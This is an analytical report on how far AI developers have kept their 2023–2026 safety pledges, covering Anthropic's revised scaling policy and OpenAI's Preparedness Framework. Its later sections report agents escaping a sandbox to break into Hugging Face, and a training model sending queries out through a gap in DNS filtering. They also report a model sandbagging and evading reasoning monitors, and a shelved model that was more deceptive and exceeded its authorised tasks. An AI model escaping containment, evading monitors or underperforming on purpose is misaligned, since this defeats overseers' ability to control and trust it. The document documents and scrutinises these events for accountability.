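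It is unclear whether the deadlines are binding. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, says they are, but adds that nobody knows what would happen to a company that missed one. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a Semafor report that calls the accord itself "nonbinding".

### Does the accord fix the earlier faults?

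Wang and colleagues recommended that future commitments be precise, suit the companies that make them, and let the public verify the results. The accord is more precise than its predecessors in one respect, because there is a clear answer to whether a company has hired an auditor by 31 December, but not to whether it has "empowered" a team.

The auditor's own question is much vaguer, because it asks only whether the controls are working. The companies agreed to meet regularly to establish standards, so they will largely decide what counts as working. The same four layers apply to Nvidia, which mainly sells chips, and OpenAI, which mainly sells models, although the text is about companies that train and deploy frontier models.

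The accord provides only partial monitoring. Unlike the White House commitments of 2023, it requires an outside auditor, but the company hires the auditor, whose reports go to a committee of the company's own board. None of the accord's four layers sends the findings to the public or the government, so customers might never learn that an auditor had found a company's controls failing badly.

The accord also asks companies to give up less than the Seoul commitments did. In Seoul, they promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below their thresholds. Under the accord, a company whose controls fail should fix them, but none of the four layers requires it to stop training or selling the model in the meantime, so it could comply fully without delaying a release.

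An outside audit could still lead to restraint if directors took it seriously, because they would find it harder to claim later that they hadn't known of a danger. The auditors would also need to be competent and free to report bad news.

### The Dumfries House Principles

In September 2026 King Charles III invited AI leaders, including Nvidia's Jensen Huang and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis, to Dumfries House, an estate in Scotland. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that runs discussions on international affairs, then worked out ten principles in confidential talks with the participants and published them on 4 December (Constantin, 2026, *King Charles’s AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI*).

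The principles are very broad. AI should serve people and the environment, its makers should share its benefits and burdens fairly, and power over it should be accountable. Developers must deal with unintended consequences, including "potential existential risks", according to ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026). The principles come closest to restraint in a heading that calls prudence at the frontier "common sense", but a company could release a dangerous model and still claim that it had been prudent.

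Some of the practical implications listed under each principle are more definite. One is that people should be able to appeal to a human when AI is involved in the most serious decisions about health, justice, education or security. Thesis9's *Are the King's 'Machina Carta' AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026) points out that critics could quote such a passage against a company that removed any way to appeal to a human, but that no body checks whether companies comply.

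It isn't clear which companies have promised anything. LaCasse, citing the BBC, lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft among the signatories of the Dumfries House Principles. The Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) mentions no signatories. It names companies whose staff helped to develop the principles, and quotes an OpenAI executive who says "we welcome" them. Neither helping to develop the principles nor welcoming them commits a company to following them.

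The principles fix neither of the earlier faults, since they are vaguer than the 2023 commitments and provide for less monitoring than the accord that most of the same companies had signed about nine weeks earlier. The foundation states that it did not aim to prescribe a regulatory system, so it would be unfair to criticize the principles for lacking auditors and deadlines. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, welcomed the principles but told the BBC that recent cyber-attacks showed companies could not keep acting as though the decisions were theirs alone.

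## What became of Anthropic's promise to pause?

The joint promises AI companies made to governments rarely required them to hold back a model, but Anthropic's own policy did. From September 2023 to February 2026, it committed the company to stop training more powerful models whenever its safeguards fell behind. The policy's published versions show how the promise changed and which changes the company pointed out.

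### The promise of 2023

Anthropic built version 1.0 around AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Its best model at the time, Claude 2, was at ASL-2. A model would need the stricter ASL-3 safeguards if it substantially increased the risk of a catastrophic attack, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic left ASL-4 undefined, but promised to write tests for it before training any ASL-3 model.

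Anthropic said it would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it couldn't meet the safety requirements for the next level. To catch dangerous abilities in time, it would test a model each time its effective compute, which counts better training methods as extra compute, grew fourfold. The tests were meant to give a warning while a further sixfold increase was still safe, so a model should not become dangerous between two tests.

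If a test gave a warning and the safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic would stop training. If closer study confirmed the danger, it would resume only after defining the next level and putting that level's security measures in place. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

Under its 2023 rules, Anthropic could not use an ordinary competitor's carelessness to excuse its own. It could loosen the rules in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, but only in consultation with governments and only where AI could help in defence. In a footnote, Anthropic said that when it measured how much danger a model added, it would not count what other companies' models could already do, because doing so might start a "race to the bottom".

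### Five terms in three versions

Anthropic replaced this text in October 2024, amended it twice in spring 2025 and rewrote it in February 2026.

| Term | Version 1.0 (September 2023) | Versions 2.0 to 2.2 (October 2024 to May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause commitment | Pause training or delay release whenever safeguards fall behind | Try interim measures first; if they fail, withdraw the model, delete its weights or pause training | No general duty to pause; delay in two situations that depend on competitors |
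| Competitor clause | Loosen the rules only in an "extreme emergency" | May lower safeguards if a rival passes a threshold without equivalent ones | Strictest safeguards become recommendations for the whole industry |
| AI research thresholds | None yet; a possible part of ASL-4 | Replacing an entry-level researcher, or dramatically speeding up AI progress | Only the second |
| Security standards | At ASL-3, thieves other than states are unlikely to succeed, and states would face significant expense | Attacks by states that single out Anthropic no longer count; from May 2025, nor do many insiders | Keep the existing protections; stopping states is a recommendation |
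| Defining the next level | Before training a model at the current one | Weakened in 2024, dropped in March 2025 | No fixed levels for future models |

The second version made a pause less likely. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) let the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversaw the policy, approve interim measures if the full safeguards weren't ready. These measures had to give the same level of assurance. If they didn't work, Anthropic would withdraw the model or delete its weights, and would pause training of any equally capable model until security was good enough. It expected such steps to be rare.

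The safeguards also became vaguer. Version 1.0 listed measures, while version 2.0 mostly described what they had to achieve. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, an outside review, accepted this because it is hard to choose the right measures years ahead. But the review pointed out that this makes the procedure for judging the measures very important, and that the procedure amounted to little more than a decision by two people at the company.

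### The changes that readers had to find

In October 2024, Anthropic announced that it was replacing the policy and listed eleven notable changes at the end of the new text. The list left out the competitor clause, which was in footnote 18, attached to a sentence about how the company amends its policy. Anthropic argued there that if a rival was already creating a serious risk, the extra risk from Anthropic "would be small", the kind of reasoning that the 2023 footnote had ruled out.

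The new clause was probably the most important change in the document for anyone relying on the pause, because it made the promise depend on what competitors did. Anthropic made this revision quietly, disclosing it in a footnote. The changelog also doesn't mention that Anthropic dropped its promise to plan its finances for a pause. The new text only required it to warn "internal stakeholders" that one might happen.

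Anthropic dropped its promise to define the next AI Safety Level (ASL) in two steps. In October 2024, it wrote that it was still working on the thresholds for ASL-4. In March 2025, it formally gave up the promise on the last page of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), explaining that dangerous abilities do not naturally fall into separate levels. It would instead reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. On its website, Anthropic described the new promise without mentioning the one it replaced.

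Seven weeks later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 safeguards. The company's 2023 policy would have required tests for ASL-4 before it trained the model. On release day, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that Anthropic had dropped the requirement. A company spokesperson told Obsolete that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and that Anthropic changes its rules through a defined process, which requires the board's approval.

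Anthropic also objected that it had defined thresholds for ASL-4, which was largely true. The March version of the policy required ASL-4 safeguards for any model that could substantially help a moderately resourced state weapons programme or dramatically speed up AI progress. The company said it had ruled out that Opus 4 needed them. This kept part of the original promise, but Anthropic had quietly revised the rest. The policy contained no detailed tests of the kind promised in 2023, and it left most of the ASL-4 safeguards for a future update.

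### Eight days before Claude Opus 4

Anthropic made another change on 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Opus 4. The ASL-3 security standard had required protection against theft by the company's own employees, except for highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. Anthropic now excluded all "sophisticated" insiders, defined in a new footnote as people who have access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access.

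Anthropic called this a minor revision. It argued that novices would be more likely to get help with a biological weapon by tricking the public version of Claude than by stealing a copy, and that few employees could steal one. Critics replied that the new exception might cover a large share of the technical staff, since Anthropic hadn't said how many people had such access. Criminals often break in by taking over an employee's account, so a company that can't stop its own staff from stealing a model may not be able to stop outsiders either.

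Lowering the security standard just before the release also raised the suspicion that Anthropic didn't meet the old one, since it would otherwise have had little need for the change. Nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether this is true. If it is, the company may have been out of compliance until 14 May, although it could have complied through temporary measures.

This change falls between an open and a quiet revision. Anthropic described it accurately on the web page where it lists updates, so an attentive reader could have found it. But the weaker standard applied to a real model eight days later, which left customers, staff and critics little time to object.

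### What the policy achieved while it was in force

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic announced in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 protections* that it had switched on the stricter safeguards. It wasn't sure that Opus 4 needed them but couldn't rule it out. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that in internal tests the model had been more effective than earlier models at advising novices on how to make biological weapons.

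The main new safeguard was classifiers, AI systems that check what users ask and what Claude answers, and block dangerous material. Anthropic also paid outsiders to find ways around them and tightened its protection of Claude's weights. Anthropic says the policy pushed it to build better classifiers than it otherwise would have. This is plausible because staff had to meet a fixed requirement before they could launch a model, though nobody can know what the company would have done without it.

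Anthropic kept its promise to add safeguards, even though it could have argued that the evidence was too weak to require them. But it describes the burden of adding them as reasonable, and it released the model. Its promise to pause was harder to keep and remained untested.

The company also admitted some lapses. In October 2024 Anthropic reported four ways in which it had fallen short of version 1.0:

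- It finished one round of tests three days late.
- It replaced some of the test tasks named in the policy without updating the policy, which was arguably a violation.
- It left out some basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, so the tests may have understated what the model could do.
- In one area it hadn't designed its tests to provide the promised sixfold safety margin.

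These were breaches, or close to it, but Anthropic judged that they had created very little risk. It responded by extending the testing interval from three months to six and dropping the fixed safety margin, because nobody knew how to measure one reliably. Both decisions may have been sensible, since rushed tests can be poor and a margin that no one can measure offers no protection. But they also show that Anthropic was willing to loosen rules it found hard to follow.

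### The last weeks of the old policy

By early 2026 one of the policy's thresholds was becoming hard to avoid. Since March 2025 the policy had contained two thresholds for AI that does AI research. A model would reach the lower one, AI R&D-4, if it could fully replace an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, and the upper one, AI R&D-5, if it could dramatically speed up AI progress.

Anthropic had quantified the upper threshold in 2024. It estimated that between 2018 and 2024 the compute used to train the best models had grown 4.2-fold a year, with better algorithms contributing a further factor of 2.8 and improvements made after training a factor of about 3. Multiplied together, these give growth in effective compute of about 35-fold a year. A model would cross the threshold if it led to two years of such progress in one year, roughly a thousandfold increase (35 × 35).

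Once a model crossed the lower threshold, Anthropic had to write an "affirmative case" that identified the main risks from a model pursuing goals its makers didn't intend and explained how the company had reduced those risks to an acceptable level. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic said its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the threshold. But it added that ruling that out confidently was "becoming increasingly difficult" and depended on more subjective judgments than it would like.

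Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed the lower threshold. Anthropic no longer promised to make an affirmative case, though it recommended that all developers make a "strong argument" for safety at the upper threshold.

The old threshold would not have forced Anthropic to pause at that point, although the timing looks bad. It required the affirmative case and ASL-3 security, which the company said it already had. Anthropic had also just published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, which partly overlapped with the affirmative case. The thresholds that required ASL-4 security were more likely to lead to a pause, because Anthropic had not yet worked out how to provide it.

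### What replaced the pause

Anthropic published its new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) on 24 February 2026. The policy separates what the company will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic will keep protections at least as strong as those it already has. It thinks the industry should also secure its most capable models against theft by states, but says it "cannot commit" to doing this alone.

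An appendix still contains a conditional promise to delay. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model, it will hold back its own until it can make a strong argument for safety. It will also delay if its safeguards are worse than its competitors' and it has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or is about to, has contained the risk. Either kind of evidence may be hard to get. In the second case, a single secretive or careless competitor would release Anthropic from the promise.

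Anthropic has mainly replaced the pause with public reporting. Every three to six months it must publish a Risk Report on all its public models and on any internal ones that pose significant extra risk. The report must estimate the overall danger and explain why the benefits justify it. If the company believes that AI is creating a high risk across the industry but goes ahead partly because rivals would do so anyway, it must compare its safeguards with theirs and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. If this reasoning plays a major part in the decision, the report needs approval from the board and from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic created to help hold it to account.

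The second replacement is the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals. One goal was to start ambitious research projects on protecting model weights. Another was to keep complete records of important AI development work and use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour. Anthropic says the goals are not "hard commitments", but that it will publicly grade its own progress and try not to weaken goals merely because it failed to reach them. By April it had met two of the goals.

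A Risk Report can't stop a model, though it can embarrass the company. The policy requires outside review only when a report covers a model above the AI research threshold and Anthropic has redacted the public version so heavily that readers can't judge its conclusions. Anthropic has since published an August report, and METR reviewed part of it critically.

Anthropic has amended the policy four more times. In April 2026 it gave the trust power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. In July it revised the AI research threshold again. It also loosened an internal check. Version 3.0 had promised that all staff with regular clearance would see the full Risk Reports, partly so that they could object if the public version hid too much. Anthropic now has to show them to at least 200 employees. It described all these changes on its website.

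### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the general public because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. The company gave it to selected organisations for defensive work instead.

The policy did not require this restriction, which was a separate decision. None of the thresholds in version 3.0 concerns hacking. Earlier versions had listed cyber operations as an ability to keep assessing, but set no threshold and required no safeguards for them. GovAI noted that version 3.0 removed them from the list. Version 3.1, which took effect on 2 April, made clear that Anthropic could pause whenever it thought a pause appropriate.

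It shows that a company may give up sales for safety without having promised to. But Anthropic could also lift this kind of restriction at any time without revising or breaking a pledge.

### The argument over version 3.0

Anthropic mainly argues that the danger from AI depends on what every developer does. If it paused while others went ahead, it says, the companies with the weakest safeguards would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. The world could then be less safe than if Anthropic had continued.

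This reasoning can appeal to each company but is dangerous when all of them follow it. Suppose that five companies can each train a model that adds two percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe. A company that expects the other four to proceed sees the total rise from 8% to 10% if it joins them, and may think its safety research is worth that. If all five think this way, the world runs a 10% risk that all of them might have preferred to avoid. Anthropic could not reason this way under its 2023 policy, which ignored rivals' models, but under the 2026 policy it can, provided it publishes its reasoning.

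The company had other reasons. It had hoped that when a model crossed a threshold, the evidence would persuade governments and rivals to act. But the tests were ambiguous, and the American government had become more interested in competing than in regulating. Some of the safeguards may also have been more than any one company could achieve alone. Anthropic cites a RAND report that found that stopping top-priority operations by the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 in ways that were easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

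Holden Karnofsky, who led work on the new version, also stressed how much effort the existing security measures had taken. The record partly supports his and Anthropic's argument that the old policy discouraged the company from declaring that a model had reached a threshold. Anthropic added safeguards to Opus 4 when the evidence was uncertain, but it had the means to do so, and it had not yet faced a threshold that required safeguards it couldn't provide.

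Critics objected less to Anthropic's reasoning than to its having let people rely on a firmer commitment. Mowshowitz concluded that the company had given up on hard commitments and would now do whatever it could justify to itself. He accepted that Anthropic had "technically" reserved the right to change the policy, but he called the decision a "gut punch" and wrote that only "statements of intent" remained. That last claim goes slightly too far. Anthropic still promises to keep its present safeguards and publish its reports, though neither promise would require it to stop when stopping was against its interests.

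GovAI published a more mixed assessment by Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund. They at first disliked the change because it made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would also have been a powerful warning to governments, and they doubted that a Risk Report admitting to high risk would get the same attention. They also worried that other companies would copy the weaker commitments without the new reports.

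They viewed Anthropic's decision to drop the promise more favourably after comparing it with the alternatives. Anthropic could have kept its promise and fallen behind. It could also have kept the promise on paper and used the competitor clause when the time came, but then it would have been tempted to claim that it was adding little risk. They thought dropping the promise openly was the best of the three options. They had never thought a pause likely, so they felt less had been lost. But they agreed that Anthropic had failed to correct people who thought the commitment was binding, and they wanted it to add some firm promises, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals.

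### A revision or a breach?

Some of the disagreement is about how firm the promise was. Karnofsky called it an "implied" commitment, and the early wording gives him some support. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic's original statement that the safety levels "implicitly" required a pause if its models got ahead of its safeguards. But version 1.0 also contains the plain words "We commit to pause training", so a reader in 2023 had good reason to take this as a promise.

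The original exception doesn't excuse the change. It covered emergencies such as a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe, but Anthropic's reason in 2026 was ordinary competition, which it had treated as no excuse in the 2023 text. Even the broader clause of 2024 applied only if a rival had passed, or was about to pass, a threshold without proper safeguards. Anthropic described the danger of pausing while careless rivals went ahead, but wrote that "this situation has not yet arisen".

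Anthropic relied instead on its right to amend the policy, which every version had included. Version 1.0 allowed changes if the board approved them after consulting the trust and the company published them before they took effect. Anthropic wrote in that version that it expected most updates to be "incremental". Version 3.0 was not, but the policy did not prohibit larger changes.

There is also no public evidence that Anthropic trained or released a model when the old text required a pause. Anthropic says no model had reached a level for which it lacked the required safeguards. The one possible exception is May 2025, when there was doubt about its security. The pause commitment therefore seems to have been untested until February 2026, when Anthropic openly revised it.

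An open revision can still be unfair to people who relied on the promise. The International Law Commission's considerations for states, applied loosely, give a mixed answer. The text allowed for changes, but some people had relied on it, and circumstances had changed less than Anthropic suggests. Anthropic had already acknowledged in a 2023 footnote that rivals might be less careful. But the hardest thresholds had since come closer, and regulation looked less likely. People who knew only the 2023 text learned in February 2026 that the promise was gone, sixteen months after another footnote had made it depend on Anthropic's rivals.

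## Have OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta kept to their own limits?

Anthropic dropped its pause commitment before any model had clearly triggered it. OpenAI, by contrast, announced on 1 September 2026 that its model Astra had reached the top danger level in its safety framework, and released the model two days later. It had stopped some of its training for two weeks that summer, and did so again for eleven days from 20 September. OpenAI had been making written promises since 2018, and whether they caused these pauses depends on what OpenAI had promised.

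### Two early promises

In its Charter of April 2018, OpenAI made one of the most demanding pledges of any AI company. It worried that developers would neglect safety in a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. It promised to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. OpenAI said a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

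OpenAI has never publicly invoked this clause, so the pledge is untested. The clause may be hard to trigger, because OpenAI decides whether a rival shares its values, takes safety seriously and is ahead. If two leading companies each think they are more careful than the other, neither will step aside.

OpenAI made the second promise in July 2023, when it set up a "superalignment" team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. It promised to devote 20% of the compute it had secured by then to this work over four years. This was less than it sounded, because the amount was fixed and would not grow with the company. Suppose, with invented numbers, that OpenAI had secured 100 units by July 2023 and then used 100, 200, 400 and 800 units in the next four years. The promised 20 units would be 1.3% of the 1,500 it used.

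OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had resigned. Leike wrote that the team had been "struggling for compute". Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI had repeatedly refused the team's requests for compute and had never given it close to the promised 20%. OpenAI moved the research to other teams, and the four years run until July 2027, so it could argue that it still has time, but no public figures show how much compute the research has received. If Fortune's sources were right, OpenAI was breaking the promise in substance within a year.

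### The Preparedness Framework, 2023 to 2025

OpenAI published its main pledge of restraint, the Preparedness Framework, in December 2023. Axios' *OpenAI touts ‘scientific approach’ to measure catastrophic risk* (2023) described a 27-page document proposing a matrix with a risk level for each kind of danger. According to AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), the company would limit a model's release or development based on its risk level. OpenAI replaced the framework with a second version, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), in April 2025.

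| Term | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangers covered | Hacking; biological, chemical, nuclear and radiological weapons; persuasion; model autonomy | Hacking; biological and chemical weapons; AI self-improvement |
| Testing | At least whenever effective compute doubles | Before release, and during development if forecasts justify it |
| Release | Only if the risk after safeguards is "medium" or lower | A "High" model needs safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm |
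| Further development | Only if the risk after safeguards is "high" or lower | Halt at "Critical" until OpenAI has specified safeguards of a Critical standard |
| Competitor clause | None | May lower safeguards if a rival lacks comparable ones |

OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It rates a model High if the model makes existing routes to such harm significantly easier, and Critical if it opens a new route. In AI self-improvement, for instance, a model is Critical if it brings about new generations of models in a fifth of the time OpenAI needed in 2024 and keeps up that pace for several months.

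Before OpenAI can lower its safeguards under the competitor clause, it must "rigorously confirm" that another developer has built or released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and OpenAI must publicly acknowledge it and stay more protective than the rival. OpenAI explained the clause publicly in its announcement, *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. Anthropic had put its own competitor clause in a footnote six months earlier.

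Rivals can also affect OpenAI's decisions less visibly, through its internal Safety Advisory Group. The group judges whether a model's safeguards are good enough, and under the framework it should consider, among other things, the "baseline risk" from other companies' models. None of the three conditions applies to this judgment. If a careless rival raised the baseline risk, the group could therefore find OpenAI's safeguards sufficient without OpenAI announcing that it had used the competitor clause. The company's leaders can also reject the group's advice, subject to oversight by a board committee.

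OpenAI left at least one change out of its list of changes, as Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, pointed out. The company had stopped promising to test fine-tuned versions of its models, meaning versions with extra training for a particular purpose. The 2025 text mentions such testing only as an example of what to do if OpenAI plans to release a model's weights.

### A dispute one level down

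The framework's High level caused an argument before any model reached Critical. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it treated as High in cybersecurity. The framework required High-standard safeguards against misalignment (a model acting against its makers' intentions) before large-scale internal use of such a model. Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that OpenAI activated some safeguards but acknowledged on page 29 of its safety report that they might not appear to meet this standard.

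OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant the requirement only for models that could also pursue a goal for a long time without human direction, an ability it had no robust way to measure. Adler and Zvi Mowshowitz both concluded that the wording was clear.

OpenAI probably breached its framework here, although no outside body could rule on the question before the release. The framework's description of the danger from High hacking ability mentions long-range autonomy, which gives OpenAI a little support. But the list of required safeguards, in the next column of the same table, does not make long-range autonomy a condition. Another table requires a report on misalignment safeguards for any model that is High in any category.

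### What the framework required for Astra

A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal.

On 7 August, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical, a conclusion it had reached the night before. Later tests removed most of the doubt. Astra broke out of a hardened browser's protections and ran commands on the underlying computer, and it combined several flaws in an operating system to gain full control. OpenAI announced the Critical rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026).

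At the Critical level, the framework required OpenAI to "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards that would meet the Critical standard. Those safeguards had to reduce the risk sufficiently during development, whether or not OpenAI planned to release the model. OpenAI had also written that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached this level.

On 7 August OpenAI paused only the work on Astra that didn't yet meet its new security requirements. This was probably consistent with the letter of the framework. The duty to halt applied to a model that had reached Critical, and by the time OpenAI said Astra had, it had written stricter requirements for isolating, encrypting and monitoring such models. OpenAI also deserves credit for acting when it merely couldn't rule out the danger. But the framework had never defined a Critical standard, so nobody outside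 OpenAI could tell whether the new requirements met it.

The expected update didn't come in time. OpenAI was still rewriting the framework on 18 August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Near the end of September, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still working on a framework to codify its new practices. The delay wasn't a breach, because the update had been expected rather than promised. But it meant OpenAI was deciding what safeguards a Critical model needed while it had such a model waiting for release.

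### Was Astra safe enough to release?

OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after its first warning. Its leaders had to be satisfied that the safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm, a standard that has no numerical threshold.

Some of the evidence was encouraging. In tests of whether the models could be tricked into helping with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. OpenAI also gave both models extremely hard hacking exercises in a simulated environment to see whether they would attack the surrounding security systems instead. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried to do so in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI at first restricted Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to selected testers and planned to give defenders wider access later.

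Other results were worrying. OpenAI relies partly on software that reads a model's written reasoning and looks for signs of trouble. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra controlled this reasoning better than Sol and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. When researchers told Astra to do badly on a test on purpose, it could do so undetected, and it sometimes evaded the monitors while carrying out sabotage they had requested. OpenAI answered that it had told the model to evade monitoring in most of these cases, and that Astra broke security rules less often overall.

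One layer of protection had become weaker in the first model that was supposed to need the strongest protections. OpenAI may still have been right to release it, since the framework allows layers to make up for one another. OpenAI published the unfavourable results on the day of the release, which gave critics evidence to use. But it had built the model, set the standard and judged whether the model met it.

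### What caused the August pauses

In July, some of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from an isolated environment during a hacking test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Astra was not involved. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, says the main model involved was an internal research model that OpenAI never planned to release. The agents reached the internet through a service for installing software packages, which they also used as a message board.

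OpenAI disclosed on 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), that it had therefore paused reinforcement learning (training in which a model practises tasks and gets feedback) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold until 28 August. Smaller training runs, some other research and product work continued.

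| Restraint in 2026 | What stopped | How long | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-week pause | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | Two weeks | Incident |
| New security rules for Astra | Astra work that didn't meet them | Until each task complied | Written rule |
| Largest planned run | One round of reinforcement learning | Until 28 August | Incident and written rule |
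| September halt | Training, testing and tool use of the most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | Incident |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | A release planned for October | A successor came out in November | Management's discretion |

OpenAI's explanations of the two-week pause varied. On 18 August it cited both the break-in and the early evidence about Astra, and told reporters that its new measures were not simply a reaction to the break-in. Sam Altman, its chief executive, wrote that OpenAI had always promised to act if it felt that "capabilities were outstripping the pace of safety and alignment", according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Two weeks later, the company said it had paused after the break-in and used the pause to harden its training systems.

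The later account fits the facts better. The pause covered more than Astra, and OpenAI used it to fix the kind of weaknesses that had let the agents escape. The framework does not require a company to stop training after a model escapes, so OpenAI could have continued without breaking it.

The written rules still had some effect. Once OpenAI decided that Astra might be Critical, it monitored every use of the model with tools, applied its strictest security to all work on it and delayed its release. It probably would have done less if it had not defined the threshold years earlier. Its duty to add safeguards is best classed as "kept under pressure", although the pressure lasted only a few weeks.

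It is hard to say how much OpenAI gave up. It reported "great cost" and delays to its research, and estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the compute used by the monitored work. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) cited experts who put the compute spent on investigating the break-in at $4 million to $15 million. That estimate leaves out the value of the lost weeks, which was probably much larger. Anthropic, which had once promised to pause, said that month that its most capable models didn't require a pause if developers followed the safeguards in a 186-page report it had published.

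### The halt of 20 September

The next pause had a simpler cause. On 20 September, a model in training was trying to answer a research question in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the outside world. It found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates website names into numerical addresses, and used the gap to send questions to another company's chatbot.

TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that OpenAI's monitors raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and it took another two and a half hours for someone to halt the run by hand. A month earlier, OpenAI had said it expected its teams to pause an activity if they could not show within 30 minutes that a serious alert was false. It appears to have missed this target by about two hours.

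The company then suspended training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until 1 October, while it investigated and added two independent barriers. It also abandoned the training run in question and planned to start again with improvements. The halt went further than the August pause in covering testing and tool use as well as training. An incident prompted it, although the model's behaviour was fairly harmless and no capability threshold had been crossed. Management decided how far the halt went and when it ended.

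OpenAI announced on 23 October that it had resumed reinforcement learning and the internal use of its most advanced models. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reported that OpenAI had barred internet access during frontier model training. Outsiders learned of the restart three weeks after the halt had ended, according to the end date OpenAI later gave.

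### One model shelved, the next released

On 28 September, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to the Wall Street Journal, it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks people had authorised.

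This case is the strongest evidence that OpenAI would hold back a finished product for safety. The company had rivals, and it was not responding to a recent break-in by this model. But it had less to lose because customers could still buy GPT-6 Astra, and a deceptive model might have driven some of them away.

A written rule may have contributed. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, it said that models of this class had to pass an alignment evaluation before staff could use them. But the framework sets no passing score, so management largely decided what counted as failing and could have set a lower standard without revising any public promise.

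OpenAI's restraint on this line of models lasted until November, when it released GPT-6.2 Astra. In December, the UK AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, with their safeguards switched off, had each broken into the institute's hardest simulated company network. It said this supported the Critical rating for both models. The framework allowed OpenAI to release Critical models if they had sufficient safeguards, so on the public evidence the November release was not a breach.

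### OpenAI's rules in late 2026

On 18 November OpenAI described its current practice in *Managing frontier AI risk*. A model goes through three stages and must pass a safety review before moving from one to the next.

In research, OpenAI keeps the model offline and monitors everything it does, because the company doesn't think alignment alone can prevent harm yet. OpenAI has its strongest models repeatedly try to break out so that engineers can find weaknesses first. A central system called the Control Room can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, even if the researchers who wrote the program forgot to include a way to stop it. If the Control Room fails, the models stop too.

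In the second stage, staff use the model for real work, with access to the internet and the company's messages and source code. OpenAI therefore relies more on alignment tests and on filters that block dangerous actions. Once the public can use the model, the company adds outside tests for its most capable systems and investigates misuse. It says it will stop training or withhold a release if the evidence falls short, as 日本時事新聞 reports.

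These rules address what went wrong in 2026 far better than the April 2025 framework did, particularly because they cover models that are never released. They are also easier to change because they describe current practice, which commits a company to less than a promise about what it will do at a named threshold. OpenAI has called formal safety arguments for each training run an "aspirational north star", so it has not yet promised to produce them.

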